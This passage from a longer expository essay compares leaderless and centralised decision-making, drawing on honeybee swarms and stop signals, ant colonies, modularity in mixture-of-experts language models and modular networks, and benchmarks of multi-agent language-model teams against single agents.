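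A scout also dances less each time she comes back. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) cites observations suggesting that the decline is roughly linear. Suppose, for illustration, that a scout performs 15 fewer runs after each trip. One who starts at 90 performs 315 runs over six trips, while one who starts at 30 performs 45 over two. The first scout starts with three times as many runs but performs seven times as many in total. Support for a poor site can therefore fade without scouts changing their minds, because most of its supporters soon stop dancing.

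Scouts can also help end one another's dances. A scout sends a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer and buzzing for about a fifth of a second. One signal rarely ends a dance, but the effects of repeated signals add up, as *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains.

A swarm chooses a site once enough scouts support it, even if not all of them do. The scouts apparently judge this support by sensing how many others are at the site. They then start piping, a sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, and the swarm takes off. Although the swarm has no leader, its members do not have an equal say, because the several thousand bees that are not scouts take no part in the choice.

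### How stop signals break a tie

In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues gave each of two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and painted scouts pink or yellow according to the box they visited. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After piping began, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, about what random targeting would produce. So the signal first suppresses dances for the rival box and then suppresses all dancing, which helps get every scout back to the cluster before take-off.

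To see what this does to a tie, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the fractions of scouts committed to sites 1 and 2, and *u* the fraction committed to neither. In the notation of Reina and colleagues, the model is

d*x*₁/d*t* = γ₁*u* + ρ₁*ux*₁ − α₁*x*₁ − β₂*x*₁*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = γ₂*u* + ρ₂*ux*₂ − α₂*x*₂ − β₁*x*₁*x*₂

*u* = 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂.

The terms on the right represent discovery, recruitment, abandonment and stop signals. Scouts discover site 1 on their own at rate γ₁. Its supporters recruit uncommitted scouts at rate ρ₁ and abandon the site at rate α₁. Stop signals of strength β₂ from site 2's supporters also make site 1's supporters uncommitted again.

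If the sites are equally good, we can drop the subscripts on the rates and subtract the second equation from the first:

d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = (ρ*u* − α)(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

The stop signals cancel out because each side silences the other at the same total rate. A small lead therefore grows only if there are enough uncommitted scouts for recruitment (ρ*u*) to outpace abandonment (α). Otherwise, the lead shrinks to nothing. Stop signals break the tie indirectly, by keeping scouts available for recruitment.

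Take γ = ρ = 3 and α = 1/3, in arbitrary units of time:

| | No stop signals (β = 0) | Strong stop signals (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to each site at the tie | 48% | 41% |
| Uncommitted at the tie | 4% | 19% |
| Recruitment rate, ρ*u* | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Abandonment rate, α | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A small lead | Halves about every 3 units | Doubles about every 3 units |

With strong stop signals, the swarm ends up with about 78% of scouts committed to one site, 11% to the other and 11% uncommitted. The winning site is random, which is fine if the two are equally good.

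Scouts have to aim their stop signals at rivals. Seeley and colleagues found that the model would stay deadlocked if scouts stopped dancers indiscriminately, because every committed scout would then run the same risk of receiving a signal. When only rivals send the signals, a scout in the larger camp has fewer opponents and so runs a smaller risk.

Ties between poor sites are harder to break, and this may be useful. In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) set γ and ρ equal to *v* and α equal to 1/*v*, where *v* is a site's quality. The tie then breaks only if β is greater than 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)². This threshold is about 1.7 for two sites of quality 3, as in the table, but 8.6 for two sites of quality 1.5. With β at 4, the swarm with the poor sites would stay tied, with a third of its scouts on each site and a third free to search. In a simulation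 of this kind, the swarm waited until a scout found a better third site and then chose it. If no better site turned up, a swarm could send more stop signals until it settled on one of the poor ones.

Reina and colleagues proved, however, that no amount of stop signalling breaks a tie between three equally good sites under these settings. To break it, scouts also have to recruit more, relative to how often they discover and abandon sites by themselves. When one site is clearly the best, very frequent stop signalling can cause the model swarm to settle on one only half as good. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) cites a similar finding, that stop signals make decisions more stable but somewhat less accurate. Reina and colleagues suggest that swarms would do best to signal little at first and more later.

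The equations also assume that every scout is equally likely to meet every other. This simplification seems harmless, because *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that break ties in much the same way on any network where information from each agent can eventually reach all the others. A more serious gap is that Seeley and colleagues recorded stop signals without blocking them. Their experiment shows which bees the scouts target, but the prediction that a swarm would deadlock without this targeting comes only from the model.

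### How often swarms choose the best site

Appledore Island in Maine has hardly any trees, so a swarm there has few places to live except the boxes researchers put out. Seeley and Buhrman gave each of five swarms a choice of one 40-litre box, which was the best site, and four 15-litre boxes. They moved the 40-litre box to a different position for each swarm, and the people counting bees didn't know where it was.

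Four of the five swarms chose the best box. Swarms choosing at random would do this well less than 1% of the time. The first swarm chose the best box even though it found that box last, nearly four hours after the first mediocre one. Scouts recruit slowly to a mediocre site, so the swarm had kept the first one as an option without committing to it.

In the trial that went wrong, scouts visited the best box but hardly danced for it, for unknown reasons. The rest of the swarm therefore had no way to learn how good it was. A centre that received a report from every scout might have identified it as the best.

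Five trials are too few to show how reliable swarms are, because four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Seeley and Buhrman also made the task a little simpler than in nature by removing any bee that danced for a site other than their boxes. They treated the box that bees preferred as the best one, which they thought was a safe assumption, but they hadn't yet measured whether colonies do better in such boxes.

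### Ant colonies against single ants

The bee experiments show that a group without a leader can choose well, but they don't show whether it chooses better than a single member would. This is hard to test because parts and wholes usually face different problems. For example, nobody can give a neuron and a brain the same task. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* points out that the comparison is easier with animal groups, since an ant may have to carry food home alone or as part of a team.

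In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (2013), Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues gave *Temnothorax* colonies and single ants a choice between two nest sites, and varied how different the sites were. Colonies chose the better site more often than single ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large.

A colony could detect small differences between sites by combining many crude judgements. Suppose each ant accepts any site above its own standard, and these standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If two sites score 0.60 and 0.65, only 5% of ants will accept one and reject the other. A single ant probably can't tell the sites apart, but a group of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one that can. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reports simulations based on this principle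 that reproduce the pattern seen in the ants, in which colonies do better than individuals on hard choices but worse on easy ones.

When the choice is easy, a single ant that visits both sites rarely chooses the worse one. In a colony, many ants start recruiting to one site before seeing the other. If the worse site gets an early lead, recruitment can amplify that lead before enough ants have seen the better site. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* gives a similar explanation, that colonies put less effort into comparing their options than single ants do.

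Colonies also cope better than single ants with many options. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, found that single ants, but not colonies, suffer from choice overload, in which having more options leads to worse decisions. Colonies presumably avoid it because no ant has to assess every option. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar, whereas colonies take less time. The colonies' behaviour is arguably more sensible, because picking the wrong one of two similar nests matters less.

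These comparisons may all be a little unfair to the single ants. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* cautions that workers rarely make such decisions alone, and that natural selection has shaped them to contribute to a colony's choice. This could exaggerate the colonies' advantage on hard tasks, but it also makes the single ants' success on easy ones more striking.

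### Ants, people and an awkward load

Choosing from a list is a fairly simple kind of decision. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) studied a task that seems to need planning. Ants and people, alone or in groups, had to move a large T-shaped load through a series of narrow openings. Roboticists call this the piano-movers' problem. The obvious move is often wrong because the load may have to turn or back up before it will fit.

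Ants did better in larger groups, although no ant understood the puzzle as a whole. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to a kind of short-term memory in the group. Once most of the carriers are pulling in one direction, they tend to continue. If the load hits a wall, it can slide along it until it reaches an opening, whereas a single ant soon loses its direction.

People did understand the puzzle and outperformed the ants on average, but working in groups didn't help them. When group members could communicate freely, they did about as well as the average person working alone, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving*. When they couldn't, they did worse, because they fell back on the most obvious moves, which everyone could agree on without speaking. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus in *The collective power of ants* that people had different ideas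 about the right sequence of moves, which made agreement difficult.

This result fits the case for central integration, because a person working alone holds the whole plan. When several people share the load, they need to exchange plans, and even free communication only raised the group's performance to that of its average member. The ants had no plans to exchange, so working together did not make them perform worse.

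Ant groups sometimes need help from individuals that know more. *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, an account of Feinerman's work by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, describes carrying teams that get stuck in dead ends until ants that know the way free them. These ants have influence because of what they have just learned, and they give no orders. It isn't clear that every species works this way. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* describes a test in which weaver ants pulled on tethered grasshoppers. Ants following a leader should swing from side to side in a regular rhythm, with wider swings in larger groups. The study concluded that the ants agree on a direction without a leader.

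Simple local rules may also produce behaviour that looks like foresight. When longhorn crazy ants carry food across ground covered with small obstacles, some nestmates clear the path ahead. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* traces this to a fresh scent mark, which prompts any ant that comes across it to start clearing. The ant doesn't need to know where the load is or where it will go next.

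### Speed, accuracy and circling ants

A group without a leader still has to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose each new scout report favours the better of two sites 60% of the time, and the group decides once one site leads by a set number of reports.

| Lead required | Chance of choosing the better site | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
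| 10 | 98% | 48 |

Raising accuracy from 88% to 98% takes more reports than reaching 88% did. A swarm can't wait indefinitely, because its bees live on the honey they carried and don't forage until they have a home. Pais and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy in their simulations of the stop-signal model, although the model didn't balance the two optimally. A single decision-maker would face the same trade-off, so it counts equally against centralised and distributed designs.

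Circling in army ants is specifically a failure of distributed control. These ants are almost blind and follow the scent of the ants in front. If part of a column gets cut off and its leading ants run into their own trail, the group can walk in a circle until most of the ants die of exhaustion. Each ant is following a rule that normally keeps it with the colony, but none can see the circle, and each lap strengthens the trail.

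Bees also amplify one another's choices, but they have two safeguards that a circling column of army ants lacks. A recruit checks the site before she advertises it, and each bee's dancing fades, so support for a site lasts only if new recruits take over. An army ant can't check whether the trail leads anywhere, and the trail doesn't fade while hundreds of ants keep renewing it.

### What makes these groups unusual

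Ants and bees in a colony have little reason to deceive one another. "All the ants in the nest are sisters, and they have common interests," Feinerman says in an article on SciTechDaily. The waggle dance depends on shared interests. If a scout bee gained something whenever the swarm chose her site, she would dance as long as possible for any site, however poor, and other bees could not judge a site's quality from the length of a dance.

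Choosing a nest is also an easy problem to divide. One scout's report on one tree is useful by itself, whereas in the two-bit game each agent's observation was worthless until it was combined with the other's. The scouts have to agree on only one thing, and only at the end, so a few simple signals are enough. Programmers working on a large piece of software have to make hundreds of related choices fit together.

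The experiments on ants and people compare a group with a single member, which can gather less information, and not with a centre that has the same information as the group. Like Condorcet's theorem, a colony's success on hard choices therefore supports pooling many judgements, but not necessarily doing so without a centre. The bees show that a group can decide without a centre, at least when its members want the same thing and can judge the options separately.

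Finally, natural selection has had millions of years to tune the rules. Reina and colleagues suggest that it may have matched the amount of signalling to the number of good nest sites within a swarm's range. In their model, the signalling needed to guarantee a choice among equally good sites grows roughly with the square of the number of sites, so going from 5 sites to 20 would require about 16 times as much. Swarms probably never face 20 equally good hollow trees, but if they did, rules that suit the usual handful could leave them deadlocked.

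## What modules do inside a single neural network

Researchers can easily train two neural networks on the same task, one with modules and one without, a controlled comparison that nobody can make with octopuses or bees. They have used such experiments to study whether modules help a network learn, and whether modules form when nobody designs them. The largest modular networks in use are mixture-of-experts language models, whose designers build the modules in.

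### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through many layers. In a typical layer, a stage called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with a router and many experts.

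Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The router multiplies the token's list, *x*, by a table of trained weights. This gives a score *h*ᵢ for each expert *i*.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: *g*ᵢ = e^(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*h*ⱼ).
3. The router selects the *k* experts with the largest weights. The others don't run.
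4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output, *E*ᵢ(*x*), by its weight and adds up the results:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* selected experts.

The model then adds *y* to *x* and passes the total to the next layer. (Some models calculate the weights a little differently, for instance by rescaling the selected ones to add up to 1.)

In this example, one token goes through a layer with four experts, two of which run. The token is represented by the list (1, 2), though real lists contain thousands of numbers.

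| Expert | Router's weights | Score | After softmax | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.237 | (−1, 4) |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | Doesn't run |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | Doesn't run |

The layer's output is 0.644 × (2, 0) + 0.237 × (−1, 4), or about (1.05, 0.95), so the next layer receives (2.05, 2.95). The router chose the experts before any of them had run, so it could not compare their outputs.

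Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral, has 128 experts and uses 4 for each token, which allows more than 10 million different sets of four. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 52 billion, or about 5%, are active for any one token, according to Mistral (2026).

Without some correction, the router tends to end up using only a few experts. An expert that does slightly better early in training receives more tokens, so it learns more and then receives more tokens still, while the others barely train. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, often by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified penalty,

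*L* = Σᵢ (*ḡ*ᵢ − 1/*E*)²,

where *ḡ*ᵢ is expert *i*'s average weight over a batch of tokens and *E* is the number of experts. If four experts have average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.27. If each averages 0.25, it is zero.

Experts can specialise by subject and still share the load equally if each batch is varied. If a batch's tokens are split equally among four subjects, each subject can have its own expert and the balancing penalty can still be zero. But if a small batch contains only chemistry, the penalty pushes the router to spread chemistry across all the experts. Lasy and colleagues, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, suggest by different arguments that balancing over small batches can stop experts from specialising by subject.

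### Why an expert is not a sub-agent

An expert is just a formula with trained weights that turns one list of numbers into another. The same input always gives the same output, because the expert keeps nothing from one token to the next. Attention, which happens outside the experts, carries information between tokens.

An expert also has no task of its own. It processes whichever tokens the router sends it, and its output is useful only after the layer combines it with the other experts' outputs. A model with 40 such layers that used 4 experts in each would need 160 of these small expert calculations to produce a single token. A sub-agent, by contrast, might be told to "find the bug in this file" and work on it for an hour, choosing its own steps.

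An expert also has no goal that could conflict with the network's. During training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts all the experts involved to reduce one shared error. Unlike the teams in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated firm, an expert has no separate score to raise. The load-balancing penalty is also part of the whole network's objective.

Findings about experts are therefore evidence about what happens when a designer divides a network into parts and training determines what each part does, but they provide little evidence about whether a team of agents would cooperate.

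### What experts specialise in

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that models' experts specialise in subjects such as medicine or law much less than one might expect. They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine fields. The router gave the most weight to nearly the same experts in each field. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts for each token, two fields typically shared between seven and eight of their top eight experts.

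Wang, Xu and colleagues call this shared group a "standing committee". Its members seem to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside the group handle knowledge of particular subjects. *MoE Lens* (2026) likewise reports that experts in some models specialise by subject to a degree, but that these models rely mainly on a few experts.

The multiple-choice test may exaggerate how much the fields have in common. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end similarly whatever their subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated prompts can activate nearly the same experts while a model is reading them, but different ones once it starts writing its answer.

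Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in tasks much narrower than a subject. They studied hundreds of experts in three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the model's calculations, and asked a language model to describe what the expert was doing. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completed chemical names, and a third responded to mentions of Iran's provinces, counties and districts.

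A second language model tested each description by using it to judge which of 20 new passages had activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Answering "yes" to every passage would score 0.67, because half of them had activated the expert.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences designed to activate particular experts in OLMoE. For instance, an expert that completes idioms should activate on "the" in "the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the chosen expert was among the top eight contributors to the target word. In 80% of cases, it was inactive on sentences written for other experts. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert picked at random would be inactive about 88% of the time.

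Lasy and colleagues think one job per expert is still too simple a description. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features that people can often describe. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. They expected the features of an expert with one coherent speciality to fall into a single group, and random features to fall into about 17. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the average was 11.3 groups per expert.

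An expert could have several unrelated jobs because the same token would rarely require more than one of them. Few tokens, for example, involve both tax law and the names of fish. Closely related jobs would come up together more often and interfere with each other. Lasy and colleagues' test is slightly biased against finding subject experts, though, because with 50 groups, a purely medical expert might well have features in separate groups for anatomy, diseases and surgery.

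The disagreement with Herbst and colleagues may come partly from the choice of passages. The 20 passages in which an expert contributes most could all involve its main job, in which case a description based on them would leave out its other jobs.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied each expert's neurons, the small units that make up its calculation. In six models, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, taking the router's weights into account, and listed the top 6.25% for each kind of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese.

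Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random lists would share about 6%. So the models do specialise by subject, but the specialised neurons aren't divided among the experts that way. An expert usually contains neurons for several subjects, and the router tends to send it more text on the subjects it has more neurons for.

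This explains how one group of researchers could find subject specialists while another found mostly shared experts. Zhou and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions and written answers on the same material shared only about 35% of their top neurons. This strengthens the suspicion that a test with only multiple-choice questions would make different subjects look more alike.

Models also differ, so a finding about experts in one may not apply to another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

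Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that experts specialise in similar tokens because earlier layers have already given those tokens similar lists of numbers. The router only multiplies and adds, so it must give nearly the same scores to two tokens with nearly the same list. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in everyday text as in text about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where the lists reflect more of the context. Explaining what an expert does therefore requires explaining how the rest of the network represents text, which is hard even for models without experts.

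Experts are modules in their wiring by the definition used so far, because the units inside an expert connect to one another and not to units in other experts in the same layer. Their functions are much less separate, because each layer mixes the selected experts' outputs before the next layer begins. For the same reason, they do not form a nearly decomposable system in Simon's sense.

### Whether modules help a network to learn

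Mixture-of-experts models have far more parameters than they use for any one token, so they may do well because they can store more for the same amount of computation. Their success therefore isn't enough to tell whether specialised modules help learning. To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers need a task whose correct division into subtasks they know in advance.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, invented such tasks and trained about 20,000 small networks on them. In the simplest kind, each example contained two inputs and a label naming a rule, and each rule combined the inputs in a different way. One rule might be 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and another *x*₁ − *x*₂. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had as many modules as there were rules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

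| Design | How the network chooses a module |
|---|---|
| Single network | It has no modules |
| Ordinary modular network | It learns to choose from the inputs and the rule label |
| Modular network with a hint | It learns to choose from the rule label alone |
| Perfectly specialised network | The experimenters assign one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialised network usually did best, especially when there were many rules, and it also learned faster. The ordinary modular network did only slightly better than the single network. With few rules, the single network often did about as well as the perfectly specialised one, and sometimes better.

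The ordinary modular networks did poorly because they seldom learned the right division of rules between modules. Some modules handled several rules while others did almost nothing. One of Mittal and colleagues' measures of this imbalance is 1 − *Rp*, where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of the work done by the least used one. If the least used of four modules does 5% of the work, the measure is 0.8. If all four do equal shares, it is 0. The imbalance got worse as the number of rules grew, and the hint reduced it only slightly.

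A single network with enough capacity can compute anything the perfectly specialised network can, just as a fully informed centre can copy its parts' decisions. But training still has to find a good solution. This is easier with the perfectly specialised network because its designers have already ruled out most of the bad solutions.

Mittal and colleagues trained these networks on unlimited data. They did not tune the networks' settings or use load balancing, which they suggested as a possible remedy. Many language models have since used load balancing, and the overlaps that Zhou and colleagues measured show that these models' neurons do specialise. It is much harder to tell whether they specialise in the right way, because nobody has a list of the true rules of language to compare them with.

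Modules may matter more when data are scarce. Suppose an output depends on ten inputs, each with ten possible values. A network that assumes nothing about the task might need examples from across all 10 billion combinations. But if the output is the sum of ten separate functions, one for each input, about 100 well-chosen examples are enough, because each function can be learned separately. Simon's safe is similarly easy to open because it clicks when a dial is set correctly, so the dials can be solved one at a time.

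*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) models this idea mathematically. In the model, the number of examples that a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the input can vary. A modular network on a task with the same modular structure needs the same number of examples however many dimensions there are. Experiments with non-modular networks on sums of sine waves broadly matched the predictions, although the networks did worse than predicted when they had few examples.

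The theorem treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which isn't true of real networks. It also assumes that each module needs only a small part or simple summary of the input, and that the answer is the sum of the modules' outputs. Boopathy and colleagues accept that giving a network modules is not enough, as Mittal and colleagues had found, so they developed a training method that aligns the modules with the task. They report that it improved results on the sine waves and on an image task built from separate parts, including on examples unlike those in training.

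Like Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, both studies support the view that the division into modules should follow the task. Neural networks have an additional difficulty because the same training must determine what each module's job is and improve the module's performance at it.

### Whether modules form by themselves

Mittal and colleagues built modules into their networks and studied whether the modules specialised. An older line of research starts with networks that have no modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) proposed in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that modules evolve because connections use resources.

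A small example shows why penalising connections could produce modules. A task has two unrelated halves with four inputs each, and the network's next layer has eight units. If every input connects to every unit, there are 8 × 8 = 64 connections. If each half of the task has four units to itself, there are only 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. Both networks can do the task perfectly, so selection for performance alone favours neither. If selection also penalises connections, it favours the network with two modules.

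*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to modules made up of smaller modules. In its simulations of evolution, networks without a penalty for connections didn't become hierarchical, even on hierarchical tasks. Networks with the penalty became both modular and hierarchical, performed better overall and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy improved adaptability even after controlling for modularity.

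This explanation of why evolution would favour modules doesn't depend on interruptions, as Simon's does. Animals' nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so pressure to limit connections plausibly influenced their evolution. It might be one reason why so few fibres link an octopus's arms to its brain, but a simulation can't show what actually shaped the octopus.

This work also doesn't explain specialisation in mixture-of-experts models, because their designers fix the boundaries between experts in advance and usually penalise uneven use of the experts rather than connections between them. In both the simulations and Mittal and colleagues' experiments, rewarding a network only for good performance often failed to produce a good division of labour, even when one existed and would have helped.

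### One controller for each limb

In a simulated body, a separate small neural network can control each limb, so researchers can change how much information passes between the limbs while keeping the body the same.

In the design from *One Policy to Control Them All* (2020), every limb runs a copy of the same small controller. Messages first travel inwards to the torso. A foot sends the shin a message based on what the foot senses, the shin combines this with its own information and sends a message to the thigh, and so on. Messages then travel back out to the feet, and each controller sets its own limb's action. Because all the controllers are copies, the same design can operate bodies of different shapes, with messages passing along whatever joints a body has.

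This is distributed control with a hierarchy of information. The torso is the only part that receives information from every leg, but it runs the same program as the other parts and doesn't determine their movements. On a body with four legs of three segments each, a message from one foot to another has to cross six joints. At each joint, a controller has to fit what it received into a new message, so details can easily get lost.

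*My Body is a Cage* (2020) tested whether such controllers worked because they sent messages along the joints, and found evidence against this. Its alternative, Amorpheus, uses attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens in a language model. Each limb can draw directly on information from any other, however far apart they are. Amorpheus clearly outperformed the earlier controllers.

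The limbs' use of one another's information also changed during each stride, in a cycle that followed the gait. Wiring that follows the skeleton always gives priority to the same neighbours. If the parts that most need to coordinate keep changing, no fixed set of modules will suit the whole movement.

Amorpheus still produces an action for each limb, but every action can depend on the state of the whole body. Its information is therefore centralised, and its success supports central integration, at least on these tasks. However, letting each part draw on every other takes many more connections than passing messages along the joints. A torso with four three-part legs has 13 parts, which need 156 connections, compared with 24 messages to pass information in and out along the joints. For a torso with eight arms of ten segments each, the figures are 6,480 and 160.

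The simulated limbs also have an advantage over real ones, because all their messages arrive before the next movement. An octopus's nerve signals are too slow for it to pool information that quickly. A robot with fast wiring comes closer, but it still needs time to process the messages. The Italian Institute of Technology's soft arm avoids this wait by letting its suckers grip before its central layer has located the object.

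Gagliardi and Seminara's simulated crawler suggests a less demanding compromise, in which a few centres each control a group of neighbouring suckers. The crawler's wave of contraction never changed, so the same groups suited it throughout. A many-armed robot that had to switch between crawling, reaching and opening a jar might need different groups for each task.

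## How teams of language-model agents compare with a single agent

Simulated limbs can exchange messages without using extra resources, but language-model agents use tokens for every message, and the total can be large. Multi-agent systems use 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's 2025 account of its own product, which Kim and colleagues cite.

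Extra computation can raise success even if the agents never cooperate. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, and anyone can recognise a correct solution. Four separate attempts will then solve about 87% of the problems (1 − 0.6⁴). A team of four agents with the same total budget must therefore solve more than 87%, not just more than 40%, to show that cooperation helped.

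### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tried to make this comparison fairly, giving all five arrangements the same tools and task instructions. They combined each arrangement with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested them on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks were run, so there were 260 configurations instead of 270.

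| Arrangement | How it worked | Average success | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent took up to 10 steps | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directed three sub-agents for up to five rounds | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debated one another's work for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
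| Hybrid | An orchestrator directed sub-agents that also exchanged some messages directly | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues report that they gave every arrangement the same total budget, but the match looks loose. A single agent could take at most 10 steps. Three agents with three steps in each of three rounds could take 27 between them, and three sub-agents with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45, not counting the orchestrator's own. Teams with an orchestrator also got less than a third as many successes from each thousand tokens as a single agent did. Perhaps the equal budget covered only reasoning and left out messages. Whatever the explanation, most of the teams seem to have used more computation than the single agent, which makes their losses more telling and their gains less so. (The single agent usually stopped before its limit, though, so a higher limit might not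 have helped it much.)

On average, then, the teams whose members communicated did about as well as one agent. The averages hide very large differences between tasks. In the next table, the last three columns give each team's success relative to the single agent's:

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
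| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The hybrid teams also scored 39.1% lower than a single agent on the planning task, so every kind of team did far worse there. The 9.2% improvement on web browsing is relative, and success rose by only 2.9 percentage points, from 31.8% to 34.7%.

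Financial analysis divides easily among sub-agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies a company's operations, and the orchestrator then combines their reports. A single agent working through the same sources one after another tended to cover them thinly.

The planning task was to craft objects in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In a team with an orchestrator, one sub-agent was assigned the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third sub-agent had anything useful to do. This is evidence against dividing a three-step job more than against using teams. An orchestrator that did such jobs itself could avoid much of the loss.

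The independent teams' poor results have little bearing on Condorcet's theorem, because the agents did not vote. When three outputs are simply joined together, the right answer may be among them without being chosen as the team's answer.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in some of the web-browsing teams. In all three model families, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents. Differences this small could be due to chance on a benchmark of 100 tasks, but they don't support the idea that a team needs its best model as the orchestrator.

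### What an amplification of 17.2 means

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. The independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53.4%. The centralised teams' failure rate was almost the same as the single agent's. The amplification figures therefore can't be ratios of these failure rates, since even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often as the single agent.

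Kim and colleagues estimated the larger figures by analysing the tokens in each run's records to see how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination between agents. It isn't clear how this method applies to teams of independent agents, which don't coordinate. These teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and Kim and colleagues' own breakdown of errors puts their rate of coordination failures at zero. Amplification also had no significant effect on success once the statistical analysis included the other measures of coordination. The ranking of the arrangements may well be right, but the figures are weak grounds for expecting a central agent to prevent three-quarters of a team's errors.

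The breakdown of errors shows more clearly what a centre does. A common mistake was forgetting something that the agent had already established and now needed. The rate of this mistake was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for decentralised ones and 8.3% for centralised ones. An orchestrator has to read every sub-agent's work before combining it, so it has a chance to notice what is missing. Communication also causes mistakes, such as misread messages and clashes over who should do what. The rate of these was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrids, where agents had to follow the most complicated set of rules.

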